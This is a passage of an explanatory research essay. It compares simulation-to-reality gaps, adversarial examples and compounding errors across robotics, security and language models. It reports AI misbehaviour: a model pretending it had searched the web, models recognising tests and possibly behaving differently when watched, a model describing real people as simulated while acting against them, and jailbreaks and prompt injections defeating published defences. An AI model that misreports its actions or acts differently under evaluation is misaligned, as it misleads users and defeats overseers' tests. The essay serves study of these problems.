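where *T*(· | *s*, *a*) gives the probabilities of what happens next when a robot takes action *a* in state *s*, *D* measures how far the simulated and real probabilities differ, and E averages over the situations the real robot meets. A similar term covers differences in what the sensors report. The performance gap belongs to one policy π and compares the total reward it can expect in the two worlds:

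*G*_perf = |*J*_sim(π) − *J*_real(π)|.

The performance gap between a crude simulator and reality can be small if the policy tolerates the differences between them. This matters because nobody can build a perfect simulator. But a small gap doesn't show that the policy works, since a robot that falls over in both simulation and reality has a gap of zero.

Many simplifications contribute to the reality gap. Most simulators treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, while real ones bend and vibrate. A policy trained with a simple model of contact can let objects slip from the gripper. A real battery loses voltage under load, so the motors may be weaker than the simulated ones just when the robot needs the most force. Real joints also wear out. Simulated people usually follow fixed patterns of movement, and a policy can come to depend on those patterns.

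Roboticists have three main ways to address the gap between simulation and reality. In system identification, they measure the real machine and adjust the simulator until it gives the same measurements. In domain randomization, the robot trains in many simulated worlds with different friction, weights or lighting, so that it cannot rely on the details of any one of them. In adaptation, the policy keeps learning on the real machine.

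Jakobi and colleagues had combined the first remedy with a simple relative of the second in 1995. Their robot, the Khepera, was a two-wheeled cylinder 5.8 centimetres across, with eight infrared sensors for detecting nearby objects. They wrote equations for its wheels and sensors, leaving some constants open, and then chose the constants that best fitted measurements of the real robot. For example, they calculated an infrared reading by sending out ten imaginary rays from the sensor and adding up

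cos β (*a*/*d*² + *b*)

for each ray, where β is the angle of the ray and *d* is the distance to the nearest object along it. The measurements gave *a* = 3515.0 and *b* = −91.4.

Jakobi and colleagues then evolved small neural networks for two tasks, moving around a box without hitting cardboard cylinders and driving towards a desk lamp. For each task they used three versions of the simulator, with no random noise, with as much as they had measured on the real robot, and with twice as much. They ran each combination five times, for 30 runs in all. When they loaded the evolved networks into the real robot, the ones evolved with the measured amount of noise matched their simulated behaviour best, acting almost identically in the two settings. Noise presumably helps because it stops a network from relying on exact readings that a real sensor would never repeat. Doubling the noise made the match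 worse, although some researchers had hoped that extra noise would help further by blurring the simulator's remaining errors.

The researchers graded the match themselves, by eye, and they admitted that the Khepera was probably much easier to simulate than most robots. Still, Brooks's near certainty did not hold for this machine. Jakobi and colleagues also describe work by Stefano Nolfi, Orazio Miglino and Domenico Parisi, who had evolved Khepera controllers that transferred badly but worked after a few more generations of evolution on the real robot.

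Simulators can now run thousands of robots at once on graphics chips. Aljalbout and colleagues report that policies trained this way have guided four-legged robots over difficult ground and beaten human champions at drone racing. Contact, soft materials and realistic camera images remain hard to simulate.

### Simulated customers

Language researchers also use simulators, usually to simulate people. By the 2000s they had built rule-based and statistical simulations of users to train dialogue systems, and they now have one language model play a customer while another, the agent, tries to help. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in a popular benchmark of this type with 451 people, whom they compared with 31 simulated users. The benchmark's 165 tasks involve airline bookings and online shopping. The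 participants received the same instructions as the simulators and dealt with the same agent.

Some of the differences are easy to see in how often GPT-4o and the human participants wrote each kind of message.

| Kind of message | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

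Zhou and colleagues convert each such pair of rates, *M* for the model and *H* for people, into a score of

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*),

which is 100 when the rates are equal. Politeness in the table gives 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48. Their overall index averages four groups of these scores with two further measures, which compare how often the agent succeeded and how users rated it afterwards. The best simulated user scored 76.0. Separate groups of people, compared with each other in the same way, scored 92.7.

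The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people, probably because the simulated customers gave all the relevant information at once and stayed calm when the agent made mistakes. It did worse than with people when paired with four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate them. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the instructions, since these models also scored low on the index.

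When the researchers told one simulator about the differences they had found from human behaviour, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The benchmark's automatic scoring, which checks whether the database ends up in the expected state, was another weak point. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures were successes. The human results are also limited, because the participants were paid to play customers and had no real trip at stake.

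Zhou and colleagues took their term from robotics and cite two robotics papers, from 2017 and 2020. Language models became common as simulators of people shortly before 2024, and by that year other language researchers had begun to question how well they imitate people. The delay was therefore short for this kind of simulator, although the study came three decades after Jakobi's. The failure was also less visible than a robot's fall, since an agent that does too well with simulated customers looks like a good agent.

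Research on the new simulators is itself divided. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews programs that predict what a language agent will see after each action, such as the next web page, an error message or a customer's reply. Like a robot simulator, such a program is mathematically a function from a state and an action to the next state. But Li and colleagues found the work scattered across research on the web, code, tools and dialogue, with little shared vocabulary.

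### Simulating a model's release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026) reports an attempt by OpenAI researchers to predict how a new model would behave with real users. The researchers take a random sample of conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next answer. An automated audit searches these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour. A grading model then counts how often each known or newly found kind occurs, and this rate is the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same count on real conversations and compare the results.

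The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 and compared the simulation's forecasts with those of an older method, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before. In only 13 cases did the real rate of some type of forbidden content change by a factor of at least 1.5 from one version to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the older method in 7 (54%). Three of the older method's six misses concerned extremism, where its prompts had drawn no forbidden answers from any version and so could not indicate a change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older method in 16.

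Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their main hypothesis, that the simulation would predict rates better than assuming nothing had changed since the previous version. It did better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (*p* = 0.66), so the hypothesis failed. The simulation usually predicted better where rates had changed substantially and worse where they had not. A second registered comparison, with the older prompts, favoured the simulation, but the researchers say it should not count as confirmation because they had corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

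The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for information. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before that model's release. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

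To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations inside the simulation. Since what users asked had not changed, any remaining difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulated surroundings. The surroundings caused most of the largest errors. Without their effect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

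Williams and colleagues introduce this finding with the words "Somewhat surprisingly". A roboticist would probably have been less surprised, and none of the 21 works they cite is about robotics. But they suspect that differences between their software and the version that serves ChatGPT users were the main cause, and they could not have found those differences by reading robotics papers. They have since corrected them.

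Their next step resembles system identification. An unreleased model cannot safely edit real files or send real messages, so another language model, the simulator, has to invent its tools' responses. In tests based on the work of OpenAI's staff, the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the program files, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. They showed a judge, also a language model, one real and one simulated continuation of the same work. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked this information.

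### Systems that detect the test

A difference between simulation and reality causes more trouble when the tested system can respond to it. Charles Ofria encountered this problem while studying self-copying computer programs that evolve through random mutations. He wanted to see how the programs adapted to frequent mutations and, to isolate that effect, tried to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his software moved the mutant to a separate test environment, measured its copying speed there, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

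Ofria deleted every mutant that copied itself quickly in a test environment. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. He had always used the same inputs in the test, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. They "played dead" during the test and copied themselves quickly everywhere else. The organisms didn't have to know anything about tests for this to happen, because the deletions left only mutants that were slow in the test, and the ones that were fast elsewhere multiplied.

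Ofria next gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the ordinary environment. This helped, but some organisms then evolved to use their speed-increasing tricks only part of the time. An organism that used a trick half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could benefit from the trick later. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the ordinary environment and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

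Language models also often recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, depending on the test, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious clues such as exam-style questions were usually enough for it to recognise a test. The rate for simulated deployment, which starts from real messages, was close to the rate for real conversations, so using real messages solved much of the problem.

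Many dangerous situations, however, don't occur in ordinary conversations. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested four models as research assistants inside a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage research on AI safety. It found no sabotage, although two of the models often refused to help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason before answering. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Even after raising this possibility, the models often went on to treat the situation as real.

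Souly and colleagues separate suspicion caused by the environment, such as an implausible tool response, from suspicion caused by the task. They took ordinary programming tasks from their own staff's use of Claude and reran them in the simulator. Given one real and one simulated transcript, the best model identified the simulated one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But models could still pick out the sabotage tests, often because the situations were so sensitive. This may be unavoidable, since people do not yet give models such work outside tests. If they begin to, the same suspicion should arise in real use, so the tests would still be representative.

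Simulated tests can be made more realistic, but the gains have been smaller with newer models. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that writes several versions of each step. A copy of the tested model criticises them, and the test continues with the version the copy finds most like real use. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 26% of tests more realistic than a real transcript, up from 10%. For Claude Opus 4.8 the share rose only from 2% to 7%, and for GPT-5.5 from 1% to 6%. The tests also drifted away from what they were meant to examine, because a realistic next step is often not the one that would reveal misbehaviour.

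### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

A robot's policy may depend on quirks of its simulator, but it does not detect that it is in a simulator. Its training also does not reward it for behaving well there and badly elsewhere, since only its behaviour in the simulator affects its score. Ofria's organisms, by contrast, lived in both a test environment and their normal one, and the fast copying that helped them spread in the normal environment was fatal in the test. Language models have some of the same opportunity to behave differently in tests, because they learn from text that describes safety tests and can compare a scenario with what they have learned about normal use. Souly and colleagues found no sign of sabotage, but they acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that misbehaved only when it was confident of not being caught.

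Domain randomization is less useful against this problem. It works for robots when the real floor's friction lies within the range the simulator covers. Varying the tool responses or the customer's tone cannot disguise a task that models never receive outside tests. Making a simulator more accurate may not be enough either, since Ofria's organisms still evolved a way around a test with realistic inputs.

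A robot's failure in simulation may be an artefact that would never occur in the real world, but it would be risky to dismiss a language model's misbehaviour on the same grounds. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, examined a case in which a model described real people as simulated while acting against them. They recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model says its surroundings are simulated, partly because some models also say this in real use. Good behaviour in such tests is harder to interpret. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of some experiments because it recognised the simulation so often that they could not trust the conclusions.

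A language model's failure after release can be harder to notice than a robot falling over. For example, a user may not realize that a model only pretended to search the web before answering. OpenAI learned how far off its forecast for calculator hacking was because it kept counting cases in real conversations. Ofria reached a similar solution when a more realistic test was not enough.

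## Adversarial examples in computer security and in deep learning

Some unfamiliar inputs come from people who want a system to fail. Spammers, for example, change their messages until spam filters let them through. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often only slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Security researchers were publishing on such inputs by 2004. Deep learning researchers, who train neural networks with many layers, independently rediscovered them in 2013.

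### Spam filters and the people who evade them

By 2004, spammers had learned to insert innocent words into their messages and to break up suspicious ones with punctuation. That year, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues complained in *Adversarial Classification* that data mining researchers had given such opponents little attention. Existing methods for concept drift did not help much, because they allowed the data to change over time but not in response to the filter.

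Dalvi and colleagues treated filtering as a game. Changing a message costs the spammer something, since a garbled advertisement sells less. The spammer therefore looks for the cheapest altered message *x′* that the filter will accept:

minimize *W*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *C*(*x′*) = innocent,

where *x* is the original message, *W* is the cost of the changes and *C* is the filter's verdict. If even the cheapest version costs more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer leaves the message alone. The filter's designer can work out this response in advance and build a filter that expects it.

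This analysis assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called that unrealistic and studied attackers who learn about a filter by sending it test messages. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they tested attacks on two kinds of filter trained on Hotmail messages from before May 2004. Adding 150 or fewer words typical of legitimate email got half of the blocked spam past either filter. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 30. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because many spammers were already using them as padding.

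*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks on learning systems in three ways. The first was whether the attacker can tamper with the training data or can only probe the trained system. The second was whether the attacker needs one particular input to get through or any input will do. The third was whether the attacker wants harmful inputs to pass or wants to cause so many errors that the owner switches the system off.

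Machine learning researchers could easily have come across this work. Chan and Lippmann (2006) introduced a special topic on computer security in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, one of the field's main journals. In 2007 the NIPS conference, now NeurIPS, held a workshop called *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*. Its organisers wanted to start a dialogue between machine learning and security researchers and to draw the NIPS community's attention to security problems. The subject soon had a name. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper by Huang, Joseph and colleagues that grew out of a 2010 talk, described it as an emerging field.

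### How small changes add up

The filters that Lowd and Meek tested were linear. Such a filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and compares the total with a threshold. A linear image classifier does the same with the brightness of each pixel:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

Suppose a linear classifier takes images of 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a positive score means "cat". A photograph of a cat scores 0.5. Someone darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. A person would probably not notice a 1% change in brightness. Each pixel lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1, to −0.5, so the classifier no longer reports a cat.

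Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give the general rule. If each of *n* inputs changes by ε in the most damaging direction, and the weights have an average size of *m*, the score changes by

ε*mn*.

The danger grows with the number of inputs. In the example, the same change per pixel would have moved the classifier's output by only 0.01 if the image had 100 pixels. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical effect is ε*m*√*n*, which is also 0.01 for the larger image, a hundredth of the effect of the deliberate changes. Testing the classifier on noisy photographs would therefore give almost no hint of the problem.

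Lowd and Meek's attackers relied on the same addition, but with fewer and larger steps. If adding 150 words is just enough to bring a message's spam score under the threshold, each word contributes, on average, 1/150 of the required reduction.

### Imperceptible changes to images

In 2013 a group mostly at Google and New York University was trying to understand what deep networks learn. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of adversarial machine learning by two security researchers at the University of Cagliari, the group looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a different answer. They expected to see a different background or an object with a different shape, but the changes were almost invisible.

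Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported finding a small change that caused misclassification for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, then a leading image network, label a series of altered pictures "ostrich". The average change was about 0.65% of the range from black to white. On handwritten digits, a change of about 6% reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got half of them right.

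Examples made for one network also fooled others to some extent, even a network trained on entirely different images, so the weakness could not be a quirk of one network. The smallest changes that worked on the first network raised the second network's error only from about 2% to 6%, but stronger versions of the same changes raised it to 43%.

Szegedy and colleagues presented all this as a discovery about deep networks, although their results include three linear classifiers. Fooling the most vulnerable of these took an average change of 0.062, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two neural networks. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that people had mistaken the problem for a flaw specific to deep networks. They trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s, then changed every pixel in the images by a quarter of its range. People can still read such digits easily, but the model's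 error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The collection of digits they used dates from 1998, so anyone who had it could have done this experiment fifteen years earlier.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly near any image because designers build them that way to make training easier. This was probably too simple. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption and found that the network usually follows different linear rules for an image and its altered version. The rules also changed more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The cat example therefore shows how tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are so fragile. Reliance on shortcuts may also contribute.

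### How much of it was rediscovery

Many researchers date adversarial machine learning from 2014, when the paper by Szegedy and colleagues attracted wide attention. Biggio and Roli call this the primary misconception about the field, and complain that work on deep networks has been "re-discovering well-known phenomena". One of their examples is attacking a copy of a model when the attacker cannot access the original. Deep learning researchers presented this technique as new, although security researchers had already used it against other classifiers.

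Biggio and Roli are defending their own priority, since they co-wrote much of the earlier work, but the reference lists support them. None of the 13 works that Szegedy and colleagues cite comes from security research, and Goodfellow and colleagues cite no security research either. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, an independent survey by Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), also found that recent papers on deep networks "seem unaware of the earlier research".

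The mathematics is similar too. Szegedy and colleagues looked for a change *r* to an image *x* that would

minimize ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*,

where ‖*r*‖ is the size of the change, *f* is the network's answer and *l* is the wrong label they wanted. This is the spammer's problem of 2004, with the visible size of the change in place of its cost. Serban and colleagues write that the early security work lacked the idea of a minimal change. That is only half right, since Dalvi and colleagues were looking for the cheapest one. What they lacked was any reason to ask whether a person could see it. A spammer doesn't mind if the reader notices some odd words, as long as the advertisement still sells.

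For the same reason, the 2013 result added something new to the earlier security work. Knowing that padding defeats spam filters would not have led anyone to conclude that a network can mistake a picture for an ostrich after a change that no human can detect. A theoretical paper, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), still credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first observation, which is fair if it means undetectable changes. Security researchers had also concentrated on systems with obvious enemies. According to Serban and colleagues, they studied programs whose job is security, such as spam and virus detectors, whereas later researchers asked whether any use of machine learning is secure. An attacker has little to gain from making a network label a dog as an ostrich, so researchers who started from the attacker's motives had little reason to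 try it.

Security researchers turned to neural networks at almost the same time. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first published in 2013, extended evasion from linear classifiers to neural networks and other nonlinear models. Like Szegedy and colleagues, Biggio and colleagues demonstrated it on handwritten digits, but their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files. They began by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For instance, an attacker can add content to a PDF file but cannot easily remove any without breaking it. Biggio and Roli call the two results a parallel discovery from different premises.

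Researchers therefore found the weakness of deep networks soon after AlexNet appeared in 2012. Linear image classifiers had been open to the same kind of failure for much longer, but neither community seems to have checked them. Deep learning researchers were slower to learn how to test a system that has an opponent. One common mistake was to test with the smallest change that fools a network, which Biggio and Roli trace to the 2013 paper's original purpose. That change is a good measure of a network's sensitivity, but a real attacker has no reason to stop there. An attacker who goes further makes the model give a wrong answer with high confidence, and the defender can't prevent this by moving a threshold slightly. Biggio and Roli recommend measuring accuracy at many strengths of attack, because the classifier that does best on unaltered inputs may be the first to fail as attacks get stronger.

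### Defences that failed

Hundreds of researchers tried to protect image networks from adversarial examples after 2014. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading deep learning conference. They left out defences with a mathematical proof and one claimed to work only against attackers who cannot see inside the model. Each of the nine papers argued that its defence worked even against an attacker who knew everything about the network.

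The usual attacks repeatedly calculate the gradient, which shows how to alter the input so that the model's error grows fastest. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient missing, random or otherwise useless, so these attacks failed even though inputs that would fool the network still existed. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, within the limits its authors had set for the attacker. They defeated six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy under attack to below 10%, and one partially. Some of these accuracy figures are for a defence without a second one that its authors had proposed combining with it.

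The other two defences trained the network on adversarial examples, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done in 2014. Under attacks with different limits on the attacker, their networks still correctly classified 47% and 15% of a standard set of small photographs. Athalye and colleagues found nothing to invalidate the claims of the stronger defence.

Ignorance of the security literature probably explains these failures in part, since security researchers had warned for years that an attacker will adapt. But the nine papers did consider an attacker with full knowledge, and security researchers had made much the same mistake. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files against the most aggressive evasion they could think of. The evasion worked on only 0.025% of the files, and they suggested that the detector's nonlinear design made it robust, but their attack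 was suited to linear detectors. Both then joined Biggio in the study that evaded nonlinear detectors, and they later showed that detectors like their own were vulnerable too.

Testing habits also contributed. Athalye and colleagues note that after researchers adopted certain gradient attacks as a standard benchmark, new defences appeared that seemed to withstand exactly those attacks. They listed five signs that a defence merely hides the gradient, such as a weak attack succeeding more often than a strong one, but cautioned that the signs might not catch every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, and that a defence could pass it and still depend on hidden gradients.

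### Language models

Attacks on language models are more like spam than like the altered photographs. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a model does something its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. The attacker usually has a motive, and the text can look strange as long as it works. The older questions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change therefore apply directly.

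Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues repeated the 2018 exercise for these systems in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They adapted their attacks to each of 12 recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority. The defences' developers had often tested them on a fixed collection of known attacks. The earlier failures, which Carlini had helped to expose, were well known by then, so a lack of contact between fields can hardly explain the repetition. Running a fixed collection of attacks is easier than spending weeks trying to break one's own method, and it gives a better score.

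Adversarial examples are first of all a security problem, because an attacker is trying to fool the system, as when a spammer disguises a message to get past a filter. But the attacker exploits a weakness that is already there. Szegedy and colleagues trained their networks in the ordinary way, and the networks learned a rule that differed from the intended one on inputs that ordinary tests would not include.

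Even when nobody intends harm, an optimizer can find inputs that a model misjudges. Training a language model to earn a high score from a reward model is a search for answers that the reward model rates highly, including answers it rates too highly. This is mathematically close to a spammer's search for a message that a filter will accept. Developers who want to know whether a reward model can withstand this search face the same difficulty as the designers of the failed defences against adversarial examples, because the reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence of its accuracy on the answers the search will find.

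## Compounding errors in robot imitation and in text generation

A system's own mistakes can also bring it inputs unlike its training data. If a self-driving van drifts towards the verge, its camera shows a view that is rare in recordings of good driving, so it becomes more likely to steer badly again. Researchers call this compounding error. A roboticist described it in 1989, and language researchers later found it in programs that produce a sequence of words or labels. The case tests the idea that boundaries between subfields hide failures from researchers on the other side, because by 2010 robotics and language researchers were already drawing on each other's work.

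### A van that had to learn to recover

In imitation learning, a program learns a policy from records of what an expert saw and did. The simplest method treats this as ordinary prediction, with what the expert saw as the input and what the expert did as the correct output.

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University used a small neural network to steer a converted Chevrolet van. *ALVINN* (1989) reports that the network learned from 1,200 artificial pictures of roads and then drove the van along 400 metres of woodland path at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train it on real images recorded while a person drove, but noted that these would never show the network how to get back to the middle of the road after a mistake, because a good driver stays there.

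Pomerleau's follow-up, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes a solution. Software turned each camera image into fifteen, the original and fourteen copies shifted sideways by up to 1.75 metres, and adjusted the steering direction for each copy to bring the van back. The network could then learn a road from about five minutes of a person's driving, and drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. The method works because a programmer can use simple geometry to calculate what a displaced camera would see and how far to turn the wheel. It would be much harder to generate the view of a robot that has just dropped a cup.

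### Why the errors compound

Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step and can never get back on course. After *t* steps it is still on course with probability (1 − ε)^*t*, so in a run of *T* steps it spends on average

Σ [1 − (1 − ε)^*t*] = *T* − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^*T*)/ε

steps off course, where the sum runs from *t* = 1 to *T*. With a 1% chance of error and 100 steps, this comes to about 37. A policy that recovers immediately from every mistake spends only *T*ε = 1 step off course. A test on the expert's own recordings would give both policies the same 1% error rate. For short runs, doubling the length multiplies the damage by nearly four, from 0.53 steps in a run of 10 to 1.97 in a run of 20.

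Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit. Let *J*(π) be the total cost of following policy π for *T* steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let π* be the expert's policy. If π disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, then

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π*) + *T*²ε.

Some problems do show this quadratic growth, so plain imitation has no better general guarantee. In the 100-step example, the limit is 100 failures, or one at every step.

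Matti Kääriäinen had proved a similar result in 2006 for programs that label a sequence and use each label to predict the next. Kääriäinen's example has two possible labels, and one mistake makes all the later labels wrong until a second mistake flips them back. With a 1% error rate, a sequence of 100 labels contains about 29 wrong ones on average. In very long sequences the share approaches half, which is no better than guessing.

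### DAgger

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The expert first performs the task, and the program learns an initial policy from the recording. This policy then runs by itself, including in situations that its own mistakes lead to. The expert gives the correct action for every situation it reached. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data, learns a new policy from the combined data, and repeats the process. Finally, the researchers keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

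Ross and colleagues proved that one of the policies produced in this way satisfies

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π*) + *uT*ε + a constant.

Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the cost grows only in proportion to *T*. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, *u* grows with *T*, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears. The proof also requires enough rounds of training and a learning method whose average result approaches that of the best fixed policy. ε may be large if no available policy can handle all the situations.

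The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. With plain imitation, extra laps by the human expert brought no improvement, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart stopped falling off. In Super Mario Bros., plain imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the recordings never showed how to get free.

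### The same problem in text

A language model writes one word at a time, choosing each based on the words before it. During training, those earlier words come from human text, but in use they are the model's own. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named this mismatch "exposure bias" because training exposes the model only to correct text.

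A few months earlier, *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) had proposed a remedy. Before each word, the training program randomly chooses whether to show the model the true previous word or the model's own guess. It shows mostly true words at first and more guesses later. In a photo-captioning test, this raised a standard measure of overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Training on guesses from the beginning gave 11.2, since an untrained model's guesses are nearly random.

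The failure is clearer in their speech experiment, where a network labelled short slices of a recording with units of speech, using both the sound and its previous label.

| Labels shown in training | Error when given correct previous labels | Error when using its own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| 25% correct, falling to none | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Always its own | 34.6% | 35.8% |

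The network that scored best on the training task performed worst in use. The two columns come from different sets of recordings, but that could hardly explain a threefold difference in one row and almost none in the others.

Ranzato and colleagues illustrated a flaw in scheduled sampling with the sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the training target is still the fifth word of the original, so the model learns to write "walk" twice. DAgger avoids this because the expert looks at the new situation and gives a new answer. Nobody had such an expert for text, since working out the best next word after an arbitrary wrong beginning was generally intractable. Ranzato and colleagues therefore had the model write whole sentences and used reinforcement learning to reward those that scored well.

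### How the idea crossed between fields

Hal Daumé III did much to connect the two literatures. In *Search-based Structured Prediction*, Daumé III, Langford and Marcu (2009) presented SEARN, a method for language tasks and other problems in which a program makes a series of dependent decisions. SEARN trains the program partly in situations that the program's own decisions produce. They took the word "policy" from reinforcement learning and based much of their proof on a 2002 paper from that field that Langford had co-written. They also reported Kääriäinen's theorem.

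Ross and colleagues, two of whom worked in robotics, cited both SEARN and Kääriäinen. They compared DAgger with SEARN and, like Daumé III and colleagues before them, tested DAgger on handwritten words. The papers on scheduled sampling and exposure bias both cite SEARN and DAgger, and Ranzato and colleagues credit Daumé III and colleagues with first advocating the central idea. Neural networks that generate text had become popular only around 2014, so the warning reached their developers within about a year.

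Bengio and colleagues wrote that SEARN came from "the context of reinforcement learning", although SEARN's abstract lists natural language first among its applications. They had mistaken a paper from their own subfield for a reinforcement learning paper, perhaps because it borrowed that field's vocabulary.

Neither Ross and colleagues nor Bengio and colleagues cite Pomerleau. Ross and colleagues worked at Pomerleau's university, so distance between communities can't explain why they didn't. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, later called ALVINN the seminal work in imitation learning. About twenty years passed between Pomerleau's warning and the general theory, much longer than the theory took to spread from one field to the other.

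### How much the errors matter in text

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) applied the theory of imitation learning to a language model. When the average error per word on human text is ε, the total error over *T* words of the model's own text should lie between *T*ε, if errors do not compound, and *T*²ε. They had the small version of GPT-2 continue the openings of 20,000 Wikipedia passages, up to a length of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). They used a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia as a stand-in for a perfect writer.

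When GPT-2 always chose the most likely next token, its total error was 61% above the minimum. About 90% of the four-token sequences it wrote were repeats, compared with 3% in human text. Sampling from the model's probabilities reduced the excess error to 39%, and a more random setting reduced it to 25%.

Researchers usually score language models by perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each next word of a human text. Arora and colleagues found that the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error per word on human text, but only 0.40 with the error per word on the model's own text. The first correlation is high almost by definition. Perplexity misses accumulated errors because the model predicts each word from the correct earlier words, just as it does in training. By then, language researchers had been citing the robotics papers for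 years but still relied on perplexity.

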